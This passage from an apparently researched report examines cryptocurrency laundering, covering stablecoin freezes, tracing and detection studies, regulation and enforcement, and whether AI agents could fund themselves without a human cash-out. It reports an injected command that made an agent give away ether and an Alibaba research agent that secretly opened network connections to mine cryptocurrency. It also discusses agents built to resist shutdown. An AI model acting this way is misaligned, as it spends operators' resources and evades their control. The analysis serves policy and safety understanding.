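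The thief then bears the price risk. Suppose bitcoin's annual volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns, is 50 per cent. Volatility is then about 14 per cent over one month (50 divided by the square root of 12) and about 38 per cent over the seven months North Korea probably took to cash out the Bybit theft. The price may rise or fall, whereas a freeze usually costs the holder everything in the wallet. A government that can wait for years may therefore prefer bitcoin, but a broker who earns a few per cent on each deal cannot afford to hold it for long.

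Coins without an issuer can also be harder to sell to a broker. A thief with bitcoin usually has to change it into USDT for the sale, and the issuer can then freeze the USDT if it knows the address. Many exchanges have stopped trading Monero, which leaves fewer buyers.

Many criminals seem to accept the risk of a freeze in return for a coin that has a steady price and is easy to sell. TRM Labs examined 34 casinos in Sihanoukville, a Cambodian city known for its scam compounds. Between 1 January and 7 September 2026, the casinos received $1.07 billion in cryptocurrency, 99.9 per cent of it in USDT on Tron. Casinos connected to a network under American sanctions received $687 million of the total. Some of the money may have come from ordinary gamblers, but even the casinos with most reason to fear a freeze had not switched to other coins.

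### Following coins to a broker

An issuer can freeze stolen coins only after someone has found them. *Tracing the Shadows* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMLGuard, a program that automates much of the search on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It starts from a thief's known address, works out what each outgoing transaction did, and follows the proceeds to the next address.

It can be hard to tell what a transaction did. After the theft of $130 million from the lending platform Cream Finance in 2021, one of the launderer's transactions took 134 internal steps and moved tokens nine times among seven addresses, just to exchange one asset for another. An investigator who followed every transfer would waste time on the public programs that carried out the exchange. AMLGuard uses fixed rules to interpret familiar patterns and a language model for the rest, with similar past transactions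 as examples. When coins move to another blockchain, it reads their destination from the transaction's instructions.

Wu and colleagues tested the program on 82 real cases involving more than $1 billion. When the money stayed on one blockchain, 94.4 per cent of the destinations the program reported were correct, and it found 94.1 per cent of the true ones. When the money crossed between blockchains, the figures were 87.6 and 93.8 per cent. About one in eight destinations reported in these cross-blockchain cases was wrong, so a person should check the result before an exchange blocks anyone's account.

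The program stops tracing coins when they reach a mixer or an exchange. An exchange pools its customers' coins, so investigators have to ask the exchange which customer they belong to. If a thief sells coins for cash, the blockchain shows a transfer between two wallets that looks like any other payment.

To link a wallet to a broker, investigators can check whether money from several unrelated crimes arrives there and then goes to the same exchange accounts. They can also make a small test purchase, as Richard Sanders did in Kyiv and Dubai. Phones, bank records and surveillance may then identify the person who controls the wallet. Warren's *National Security Advisory* cites American agents and prosecutors who say they need a great deal of information beyond the blockchain. The advisory, from Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee, argues for stricter laws, so it emphasises such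 difficulties.

Investigators also have limited time. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that by 27 November the launderers of the Binance money were moving closer to cashing out some of it. They were swapping coins and hiding their tracks through small online services, including one that the FBI had urged in October not to help them. Redbord said recovering more of the money depended on finding it at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it.

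### Detecting crowds of hired launderers

A hacker's own wallets often behave alike, which helps a tracing program recognise them. But the "running point" brokers and mule teams described earlier use many ordinary people whose habits differ. Li, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration*, tried to detect this kind of laundering on Tron.

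The researchers found the five most active Telegram chats advertising such work and collected the addresses posted there. They took every transaction in 30,000 consecutive Tron blocks (roughly 25 hours) from a period when those addresses were busy. The sample contains 2.6 million transactions, and a public website's risk warnings marked 252 of them, about one in 10,000, as laundering.

Tron users can cover the transaction costs of other accounts. The researchers treated accounts connected in this way as a group and trained a neural network on two tasks at once: deciding whether a transaction was laundering and whether it took place within a group. The training minimised

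L = L_m + λL_g,

where L_m is the error on laundering, L_g is the error on groups, and λ, set at 0.5, is the weight given to the second task. Learning about groups pushed the network to treat their members' transactions as related even when they looked different.

The network reached an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that really carry the laundering label, with recall, the share of labelled transactions that the network finds:

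F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were both 0.95 across the whole sample, the network would find about 239 of the 252 laundering transactions and raise about 13 false alarms. The score was 0.85 without the group information and 0.72 with only a tenth of the training labels.

The study also reports an AUC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen laundering transaction would receive a higher score than a randomly chosen other transaction 98 per cent of the time. Because laundering is so rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the sample would produce about 26,000 of them.

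The main weakness is that the study treated the website's warnings as the correct answers. It counted any laundering transaction the website had missed as innocent, so the F1 score measures agreement with the warnings and may overstate how much laundering the network would find. The data also covered only about a day, which is too short to show whether the method would still work after launderers changed their habits. The scores were lower on records of two thefts, at 0.89 for one from an exchange and 0.81 for one from a bridge, a service that moves coins between blockchains. Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only transactions, and investigators would still have to find out who was behind them and who paid the renminbi.

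### International, American and Chinese rules

FATF's standards have no direct legal force, so each country has to write them into its own law. The standards call for businesses that exchange cryptocurrency, including OTC brokers, to be licensed or registered and to check customers' identities as banks do. Many countries have passed such laws without enforcing them. FATF's 2026 stablecoin report focuses on a different gap, payments between wallets that users control themselves.

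In the United States, the GENIUS Act treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their direct customers, report suspicious activity and obey sanctions. Greytak and Burkhart point out that coins then pass to people the issuer has never dealt with, and they want issuers to monitor those later transfers too. Issuers can see the transfers on the blockchain, but monitoring them would give private companies more reason to freeze strangers' money.

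American law is less clear about decentralised services. The Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that some of its programs were not "property" that the Treasury could block under sanctions law, because nobody could alter them. The Treasury later removed the mixer from its sanctions list. Greytak and Burkhart propose placing duties on people who control or profit from such services, while exempting those who only publish code.

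Warren says the draft law on cryptocurrency markets would exempt many businesses connected to decentralised services and leave the Tornado Cash problem unsolved. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025, but it had stalled in the Senate by early 2026, according to *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026), an article from the consultancy Kroll.

Enforcement of the existing rules has also weakened, according to the same article. American penalties for money laundering and related failures fell 61 per cent in 2025, to about $1.7 billion. The Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency crime unit, and the tax-service office that supervises non-bank financial companies lost a third of its staff, leaving 139 agents. Kroll sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but staff cuts of this size would reduce the number of firms that officials can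 inspect.

China instead bans the cryptocurrency trade, though owning coins is not in itself a crime. In September 2021 its central bank and nine other bodies declared that businesses exchanging cryptocurrency were engaging in illegal financial activity. In August 2024 the country's highest court and top prosecutor's office added virtual-asset transactions to the recognised methods of money laundering. Prosecutors can also charge people with running an illegal foreign-exchange business if they use USDT to turn renminbi into foreign currency for profit, even if their customers earned the money lawfully. The ban may help underground brokers who are willing to risk prison, because it removes their lawful competitors but does not reduce the demand for dollars.

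### A laundering service and a man who talked to strangers

On 10 June 2026 police closed AudiA6, a service that allegedly laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*, reports that the service's operators used thousands of stolen identities and accounts. Europol, the European Union's police agency, linked AudiA6 to at least 15 ransomware operations and major cryptocurrency thefts.

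Clients contacted AudiA6 through private messaging apps. Money mules helped move the stolen coins to its wallets, and clients received laundered funds in under an hour for a commission of up to 10 per cent. AudiA6 probably usually paid in cryptocurrency, since a courier would need longer to deliver banknotes.

The stolen identities hid the operators' names from the companies that held the accounts. But if thousands of accounts send coins to the same service's wallets, investigators who identify one account can look for the others. Police arrested two alleged administrators, a Ukrainian and a Russian, in Georgia and seized more than 30 servers, which may contain client information.

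The authorities froze or seized about €778,000 in cryptocurrency, or 0.2 per cent of the money AudiA6 allegedly laundered. The operators' income is a fairer comparison. At commissions of 3 to 10 per cent, they would have earned between €10 million and €34 million, and the amount frozen or seized equals 2 to 8 per cent of that.

In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a British businessman living in Hong Kong with laundering money he believed came from hacking. According to MLex's *UK businessman offered laundering services to hackers, sex traffickers, US says*, court documents allege that he was also willing to handle money from drug trafficking, sex trafficking and sanctions evasion.

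The word "believed" suggests an undercover operation. American law allows prosecutors to charge someone who launders money that an agent has described as criminal, even if no crime produced it. Such a case doesn't require tracing stolen coins. Brokers have to discuss business with new clients, and using stolen identities doesn't protect them if a client works for the police.

### Why the estimates differ

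If a thief sends $1 million to one launderer, who passes it to a second, who passes it to a third, the three launderers' wallets receive a total of $3 million, although only $1 million of criminal money has entered the system. One estimate can therefore be several times larger than another just because it counts receipts at more stages.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, $16.1 billion | 2025 | Coins entering known wallets of Chinese-language launderers, excluding guarantee platforms |
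| TRM Labs, over $100 billion | 2025 | Money that Chinese laundering networks "processed" |
| FinCEN, $312 billion | 2020 to 2024 | Suspicious activity in reports about Chinese passport holders, mostly from banks |
| Chainalysis, $154 billion | 2025 | Coins entering known illicit addresses of every kind |
| TRM Labs, $158 billion | 2025 | Illicit cryptocurrency flows of every kind |

TRM Labs' figure for Chinese networks, which Warren quotes, is more than six times Chainalysis's. TRM calls the networks "critical infrastructure for global illicit markets", which suggests a wider definition, perhaps including the guarantee platforms. Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, but adding a full year at that rate, about $24 billion, to Chainalysis's total would still leave most of the gap unexplained. TRM probably includes other services, attributes more wallets to the networks,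 or counts more transfers between them.

FinCEN's total averages about $62 billion a year, but it can't be ranked against the other two figures because it mainly covers activity at American banks, some of it lawful. Adding it to a blockchain estimate would count some money twice and still leave out cash that neither banks nor tracing firms noticed.

The broadest totals agree more closely, but they cover all illicit activity, not just laundering. Corwell describes TRM's $158 billion as "laundered", although a payment to a sanctioned company can be illicit without anyone trying to disguise it. Li and colleagues cite another tracing firm, Bitrace, which in 2025 put illicit stablecoin transactions at $649 billion and the part entering laundering addresses at $86.3 billion. Bitrace's first figure is more than four times either of the broad totals in the table, so the amount of illicit activity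 remains uncertain even though Chainalysis and TRM Labs report similar totals.

### Does enforcement reduce laundering or move it?

Enforcement reduces what some criminals can spend. The Binance thieves cannot sell their frozen stablecoins, though they may still be able to launder the rest. But when a launderer is banned or arrested, the clients still have money to launder, so they look for someone else. After Telegram removed Huione's marketplace, its vendors moved to Tudou and Xinbi within weeks.

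Clients can also change coins. Greytak and Burkhart note that the military wing of Hamas publicly moved away from raising money in bitcoin after investigators traced donations. The issuer of the Russian stablecoin A7A5 helped its users do so. Warren reports that after wallets holding A7A5 came under sanctions, its operators destroyed $400 million of the coins and immediately issued the same amount to new wallets. Tether uses a similar power to take coins from criminals, so police benefit from the ability to freeze a stablecoin only if its issuer cooperates.

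Activity on Tornado Cash fell by 60 per cent under sanctions, which is part of the case for a lasting reduction in laundering. The fall shows that sanctions can deter people from using a program nobody controls, but total laundering may not have declined, because some of those who left were probably lawful users and some criminals may have switched to other mixers.

Rising prices would suggest that moving funds is costly. A rough calculation suggests that freezes alone add only a modest cost to an average transfer. If stablecoins made up 84 per cent of Chainalysis's $154 billion total, criminals received about $129 billion in them in 2025. Tether froze $2.24 billion in twelve months, or 1.7 per cent of that amount, although the two periods may not match exactly. If a coin passed through five criminal wallets and faced the same independent risk at each, it would have about an 8 per cent chance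 of being frozen.

Coins that sellers admit are stolen sell at discounts of 10 to 20 per cent, which suggests that buyers consider them riskier than the average coin. Russian-speaking launderers in London raised their commissions after the National Crime Agency made arrests. But police pressure on couriers may barely change the 2 per cent or less that Chinese networks charge cartels, as long as the buyers of dollars pay for most of the service.

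The timing of the American enforcement cuts is weak evidence that they increased illicit cryptocurrency flows. Those flows reached a record in 2025 while penalties fell, and Corwell suggests that weaker enforcement may embolden criminals, but he also attributes the increase to sanctioned governments' use of cryptocurrency and to better detection. Greytak and Burkhart report TRM Labs' finding that illicit activity fell as a share of all cryptocurrency volume that year, which would be surprising if weaker enforcement were the main cause of the increase.

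The evidence therefore best supports the view that closing a service usually moves laundering elsewhere and raises prices for holders of recognisably stolen coins. Freezes and seizures do more, because they take the money as well as the means of moving it, but they have reached only a small part of the total. The evidence on prices is the weakest part of this judgement, because nobody publishes a regular series of launderers' fees that would show what the same service cost before and after most of these actions.

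## Could software hold and spend money without a human cash-out point?

Hackers and cartels hire brokers because the things they want, such as houses, guards and weapons, are mostly sold for fiat money. A software agent instead needs computing power, data and access to an AI model, and some companies sell all three for cryptocurrency. An agent might therefore spend cryptocurrency for a long time without dealing with a broker, courier or underground banker.

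### Holding the key

A program needs only a private key to hold coins, as does anyone who keeps their own wallet, and no bank has to accept it as a customer. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) call this "sovereignty" and treat it as one reason to worry about agents with wallets.

Keeping the coins is harder. The key is usually stored on somebody else's computer, whose owner may be able to copy the key or switch the computer off. An issuer can freeze stablecoins wherever the key is. Outsiders may also be able to trick the agent. An attacker inserted a command that made AIxbt, an agent that owned ether, send away about $100,000 of it. Mistakes can cost even more, since nobody can reverse the payment. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip.

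### Paying a web server

The best-documented way for software to spend cryptocurrency is x402, a payment protocol that the exchange company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) traces the name to the web error code 402, "Payment Required". The 1997 standard for web traffic reserved the code for websites that might one day charge visitors, but nobody could collect small payments cheaply.

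1. A program asks a server for something, such as an answer from a language model.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address and the coin it accepts.
3. The program signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.
5. The server supplies the answer.

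The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase. Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Over 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents. A card fee could exceed the price of a purchase that small.

The number of payments is a poor measure of the amount of trade. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth only $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

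Some of the remaining buyers were ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as AI agents. Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, and gave a share of 7.5 per cent, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test counted only those payers who also kept up this pattern for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or had paid more than one seller. It gave a share of 0.6 per cent, or about $150,000. Both tests miss agents that repeatedly buy one thing at one price, so even the higher estimate may be too low.

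In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They mapped the payments on Base over 280 days, along with the transfers that funded the payers and those that sent money back. In 21 per cent of the payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or belonged to a group that let no money out. Another 64 per cent passed between wallets in a single linked group. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents could produce such linked payments legitimately, but they still aren't evidence of independent customers.

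Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators cover the fees, which totaled about $356,000 for all the payments on Base in the study. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of one another.

| Estimate | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge, everything on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
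| Hodge, after removing doubtful payments | | $25.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues, everything on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, most that could be independent trade | | $20.3 million |
| Ling and colleagues, amount that clearly reached an advertised service | | $0.19 million |
| Visa, after its own adjustments, since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

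The last row comes from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which also reports that a rival protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Three sets of researchers using different methods agree that the real trade is much smaller than the headline total. Hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, about 120 times the headline total of $52.7 million that Hodge counted over 16 months, so they could not have spent their haul in this market.

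Nearly all of the money, 99.6 per cent in Hodge's data, was in USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues and can freeze.

### What coins buy in 2026

Access to AI models is the largest category of agents' purchases in Chainalysis's data, according to FintecDaily. It gives typical prices of 2 cents for a question and 8 cents for a piece of code. Data and search services come next. Agents also pay for computing power and for tools that check code for security flaws.

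*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes websites where agents can hire people for physical tasks, and cloud services, still emerging, that rent out computers for cryptocurrency. The table combines this evidence with cases from earlier sections. Its entries on premises, electricity and hardware are judgements based on how those businesses normally charge.

| Purchase | Can the buyer pay in coins? | What the seller still needs |
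|---|---|---|
| Model access | Yes, from some sellers | Fiat money for computing and staff |
| Data, search and code tools | Yes, often per request | Fiat money for staff and servers |
| Computing and storage | Yes, from a minority of providers | Fiat money for electricity, buildings and chips |
| Freelance work | Sometimes | Usually fiat money for the worker's living costs |
| Gift cards | Sometimes | A buyer for the coins |
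| Premises and electricity | Rarely | A named customer and payment in fiat money |
| Most hardware | Rarely from the manufacturer | Fiat money and somewhere to deliver |

Gift cards widen the choice of shops, because a shop that refuses coins will accept its own card. Tian Yinyin sold some of his bitcoin for gift cards, but only in small amounts. Payment cards linked to cryptocurrency widen the choice more. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* reports that spending on such cards had nearly returned to its earlier peak by the end of 2025. When a customer uses one, the company behind the card handles the exchange and the shop receives ordinary money. That company normally asks who the cardholder is, so an agent would need a person to apply.

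Fewer sellers accept coins than advertised. Ling and colleagues found that x402's main catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these used only 811 separate addresses because a few operators had listed thousands of near-copies. Just 249 of those addresses had ever earned $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites hosting the services, only 52 per cent returned a working request for payment.

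What agents buy has also changed quickly. Hodge found that much of the spending in late 2025 went on speculative tokens. A single payment program then dominated the first half of 2026, and spending on AI services recovered around the middle of the year. Because the market is so small and unsettled, it is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what an agent could count on buying next year.

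Few landlords and power companies accept cryptocurrency, but an agent can avoid paying them directly by renting a computer. The hourly price covers the building, the electricity and the chips. The agent pays the cloud provider in cryptocurrency, and the provider pays its own suppliers in fiat money.

### Oil for USDT

Much larger cryptocurrency purchases have involved oil. American sanctions made it hard for Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, to receive dollars through banks. ForkLog's *Expert*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says PDVSA began demanding USDT in 2020. Kitco News (2024) repeats a Reuters report that the company planned to increase its use of digital currencies after the US Treasury declined to renew a licence for trading with it.

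The economist Asdrúbal Oliveros estimated that about 80 per cent of Venezuela's oil income arrived in the stablecoin USDT. Blockworks says oil sales brought in roughly half of the country's revenue, which would mean that about 40 per cent of all revenue came in USDT. Several outlets repeat the 80 per cent figure, but they all rely on Oliveros's estimate.

PDVSA asked for half the price of its oil in advance in USDT, according to Blocktrainer's *Venezuela is increasingly relying on the USDT stablecoin for oil exports*. Some oil traders' compliance departments would not approve such payments, so those firms still dealt through middlemen. Unlike a thief cashing out stolen coins, these buyers held dollars and needed USDT.

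The Polish energy company Orlen lost heavily on a deal of this kind, which began in November 2023. PCWPlus' *230 millió dollár ragadt be egy lengyel olajcég kriptós venezuelai üzletében*, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reports that Orlen's Swiss trading arm paid $230 million in advance for 6 million barrels of oil. Much of the money became USDT, which Venezuelan intermediaries received in wallets stored on USB sticks. Most of the oil never arrived. Although paying in cryptocurrency bypassed the banks, the deal still depended on trusting the intermediaries.

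Venezuela then held coins but had bills to pay in other money. It had difficulty selling its USDT, according to a social-media post reproduced in SQ Magazine. The post is weak evidence, but a sanctioned government with a large stock of coins that can be frozen could expect such difficulty.

Conditions changed after the arrest of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *US Account Took In US$12.26B Venezuelan Oil* (Rio Times, 2026) cites a confidential report by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that an account under American control had taken in $12.26 billion of Venezuelan oil money. Most of it went back to Venezuela. Large sums moved through an ordinary account once the United States allowed it, which suggests that PDVSA had used USDT because sanctions kept it from using banks rather than because it preferred cryptocurrency.

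### Where the cash-out goes

The claim that software could do without a cash-out can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

"Without a human cash-out point" may mean only that the agent itself never deals with one. This is already true of some purchases. For example, an agent with USDC can pay for a language model's answer without dealing with a bank, a broker or anyone who handles fiat money.

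A bolder version, in which nobody in the chain cashes out, would require every seller to pay all its costs in coins. Suppose an agent pays a cloud provider 100 USDC, and the provider can pay only 30 per cent of its costs in coins. It exchanges 70 USDC for dollars and passes on 30. If the same is true of its suppliers, they exchange 21 and pass on 9, and their suppliers exchange 6.3 and pass on 2.7. After three sellers, more than 97 per cent of the money has become dollars. In general, if each seller can pass on a share *s* of what it receives, the share still in coins after *n* sellers is *s*^*n*. Even if every seller could pay 90 per cent of its costs in coins, more than half of the money would have become dollars after seven sellers.

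A seller can delay the exchange by saving the coins, but staff, tax offices and power companies mostly want fiat money, so somebody usually has to exchange the coins eventually. Paying in coins therefore moves the cash-out to the seller, as it would if North Korea paid a supplier in USDT.

When software pays a cloud provider in cryptocurrency, the provider has to exchange the coins for ordinary money. The provider is usually a registered company with a bank account, and it can sell the coins to a regulated exchange at close to the market price, without a cash courier. This solves almost all of the cash-out problem for an agent that earned its coins honestly. If the coins were stolen, the provider takes on the risk that an exchange will block the deposit. A provider that understands this risk has a reason to check where payments come from, refuse doubtful ones or charge more.

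Software might not need a human cash-out point if sellers spent their coins with other sellers who accept them, so that the money kept circulating. Ling and colleagues found very little circulation of this kind on Base. They measured how often an address that paid another was also paid by it. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means every such relationship runs both ways, the result was 0.025. About a fifth of payments went to recipients that never paid anyone through x402, and the largest sellers shared hardly any customers.

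Where money did circulate, it often returned to its owner. One operator's wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98 per cent of it back to the wallet that had funded the payers. This closed loop brought the operator nothing from outside.

A seller who spent USDC by ordinary transfer would appear in x402 data to have spent nothing. Lawful billing also runs mainly in one direction. A power company, for example, rarely buys anything from its household customers. The study therefore shows that x402 had not become a closed economy by June 2026, but it does not show that one is impossible.

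Venezuelans make more than $1 billion of transactions in digital dollars each month, according to Digital Journal's *Venezuela turns to digital dollars as monthly crypto trades top $1 billion* (2026). That is about 300 times x402's monthly average. But the word "trades" in the headline suggests that some of these transactions are currency exchanges, and anyone who swaps coins for bolivars is cashing out. Even where people use coins every day, the coins seem to circulate alongside fiat money instead of replacing it.

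However, an agent may not need a closed economy. It can keep running as long as a few sellers accept its coins and are willing to exchange them. How long they do so depends on how well their own cash-outs work.

### Hiring a broker from a distance

An agent that does need fiat money would still depend on people to cash out, but it could try to hire a broker. Brokers already take orders by message from clients they never meet, so a broker would not have to know that the client is software. The agent would have nowhere to receive the money, so the broker would have to pay a supplier directly, as Sim Hyon Sop's brokers allegedly did for North Korea, or pay someone who let the agent use their name.

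The broker might keep the coins. Suppose the fee is 5 per cent and an agent sends $10,000. The broker can earn $500 by doing the job or take $10,000 by disappearing. The broker would have to complete 20 such deals to earn as much in fees as they could steal from one, whatever the size of the deals. Unless the broker expects a long run of business, something else has to discourage cheating.

Other clients have ways to discourage it. Migrants know the hawala dealer's family, cartels can threaten violence, and North Korea can offer years of large orders. An unknown agent has none of these. Escrow on a Telegram marketplace may help, but the agent then has to trust the marketplace, and authorities have closed or seized several.

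The broker might also inform on the agent. A broker facing prison can offer the police messages, payment addresses and the name of whoever received the fiat money. This information might lead them to the agent's operator or to the computer it runs on. A broker who discovers that the client is software may also want to stop working for it, much as people who rent out their accounts often want to stop when they learn that they are working for North Korea.

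The broker might also be a police officer. The American case against a British businessman in Hong Kong suggests that officers already pose as launderers' clients, and they could pose as launderers too. A software agent that finds brokers by message can judge them by little except advertisements and reviews, which an officer can also produce.

Human criminals who work at a distance face these risks too, and many still succeed. North Korea probably cashed out the whole Bybit theft through hired launderers. The risks therefore make remote hiring expensive and unreliable for software, but not impossible. They are worse for an agent that, unlike North Korea, has no bankers abroad who could meet brokers in person and judge whether to use them again.

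### Earning enough to keep running

Stolen coins eventually run out, so an agent needs an income to run indefinitely. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can pay for its own operation without ongoing human help. Such an agent would have to work without supervision, obtain and spend its own resources, survive the loss of any one computer, and adapt when conditions change. They say no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but that one is possible in the near term.

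An agent can fund itself when its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a day. The costs are AI model use (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), rented computers and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx), and failed attempts (C_retry). In the invented example below, E[R] is $60 a day.

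| Daily cost | Total | Payable in coins | Payable only in fiat money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| Tools | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| Computers and storage | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| Transaction fees | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Failed attempts | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Total | $55 | $47 | $8 |

The agent meets the condition with $5 to spare and can pay 85 per cent of its costs in coins, but it may still be unable to run alone. If all $60 arrives in coins, $13 remains after the coin bills, and someone has to turn $8 of that into fiat money each day. If customers pay $40 in coins and $20 into a bank account, the agent is $7 short of coins. It then has to buy coins, and it also needs a person whose name is on the account. The condition in the formula is necessary for independence, but it is sufficient only if the agent's income and its essential bills are in the same kind of money.

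An agent can also run out of money even if it earns enough on average. One that averages $60 a day might earn $600 one day and nothing for the next nine. It would need about $500 in reserve to cover those nine days, and that reserve could be stolen or frozen.

Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that covers its costs may still depend on one host or on an account that requires identification, and that whoever controls that host or account can stop the agent however much money it has.

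Qu and colleagues' evidence on earnings is now mainly of historical interest. They cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5 per cent of a set of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard, and a developer's report that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the paper also mentions a 2026 demonstration in which agents produced a 100,000-line program for translating computer code, with little human guidance. The 2.5 per cent figure should not be used to judge what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

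Even if an agent can do the work, the newer payment data show few paying customers. In the catalogue that Ling and colleagues examined, the median seller with any payments had received $3.96 in total, which would run the agent in the example for less than two hours. Hodge estimates that the agents using x402 move $5,000 to $11,000 a month between them. If agents' only income came from one another's purchases, that sum would cover the costs of three to seven agents at $55 a day each.

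These figures leave out money agents may earn elsewhere, such as from trading or from freelance work that customers pay for through a bank. Nobody seems to measure agents' revenue and costs together on a large scale, a gap that Qu and colleagues also identify. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against the idea that agents can support themselves.

They answer the objection that paying for itself is too hard for an agent by arguing that it doesn't have to be good at everything, since profits in a narrow line of work or at certain times could be enough. This is reasonable, though an agent with irregular profits needs larger reserves. They also argue that cloud providers and governments could affect how common such agents are but could not rule them out, because agents could spread across providers and countries. This is a large concession, because three such agents would be much easier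 to manage than three million.

### What people supplied

The agents that have controlled money so far all relied on people. The best-known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account. Marino and Juels report that someone gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing a token called GOAT, and that its promotion of the token helped raise the value of its holding to over $1 million. That gain also depended on buyers bidding up the price. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on selling such tokens, an income that can vanish when a platform changes its rules.

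Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, or use computers to earn newly created coins, without being told to. This is the clearest of the cases in which software tried to obtain money by itself, and mining needs no customers. But the agent presumably used the researchers' own computers and electricity, so it was turning someone else's resources into coins rather than covering its own costs.

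Grigera Naón explains that developers put stablecoins in the wallets of agents that buy services through x402, then let the agents spend them without approval for each purchase. In the third quarter of 2026, about 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 per cent a year earlier. Half of new wallets made their first payment within 18 minutes of receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025. Chainalysis reads this as a sign that developers now use agents for continuing work. The deposits also suggest that people still pay for that work, although some could be the agents' own earnings.

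No agent in these cases hired a launderer. The agents lost, spent or gained coins, and people handled any exchange into fiat money.

### Automation without independence

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates new dangers when an agent makes mistakes, pursues the wrong goals or works for a criminal. Nobody can reverse the agent's payments, its addresses carry no name, and the programs it places on a blockchain may keep running after someone shuts it down. They imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its owner tells it to increase its holdings. They want developers to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because money lets an agent do many other things, including hire people.

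They do see a remaining point of control where coins leave the blockchain. They define off-ramps to include places that exchange coins for goods and services, as well as those that pay out fiat money. By that definition, an agent needs an off-ramp to buy anything useful in the physical world, and the cloud provider that accepts its coins is one. Rules for sellers might therefore reach an agent that never uses an exchange. But most countries wrote their identity rules for banks and exchanges, not for companies that sell search results for a few cents each.

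Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of both fields, that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to resist interference. Modern agents already decide a good deal for themselves, and a wallet adds nothing to that ability. It also does not protect them from interference, because an operator can still shut down the computers they run on. A wallet does let an agent pay without asking a person each time, but some ordinary payment companies already offer the same convenience.

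This rebuts the more excited advertising about agents with wallets, but it does not refute Marino and Juels. Juels helped write and edit the survey, which lists unstoppable agents among the dangers researchers should study. People seem to disagree mostly because they have different agents in mind. Shutting down the computer works when a known company runs the agent and wants to stop it, but less well when the operator is anonymous, has lost interest or is profiting from the harm. In those cases, the agent could use a wallet to pay to keep running, though the wallet doesn't create the situation.

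Marino and Juels suggest that developers test agents' ability to use blockchains before releasing them, and build off-switches into the programs that agents place on them. They also suggest training fraud-detection systems to recognise agents' behaviour. Off-switches would help most with honest developers' mistakes, since a criminal could leave them out.

### Who is the customer?

Identity rules are designed around a customer, but when an AI agent holds the wallet, the customer could be the person who deployed the agent, the company that made the AI model or the developer of the software that connects the model to the wallet. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that criminals could exploit this uncertainty to hide who really owns the money.

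They suggest dividing the duties. The person who deploys an agent would prove their identity and link it to the agent. The company that runs the platform would monitor payments and report suspicious ones. The agent would count as an automated process with no duties of its own. This fits existing law, since no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions.

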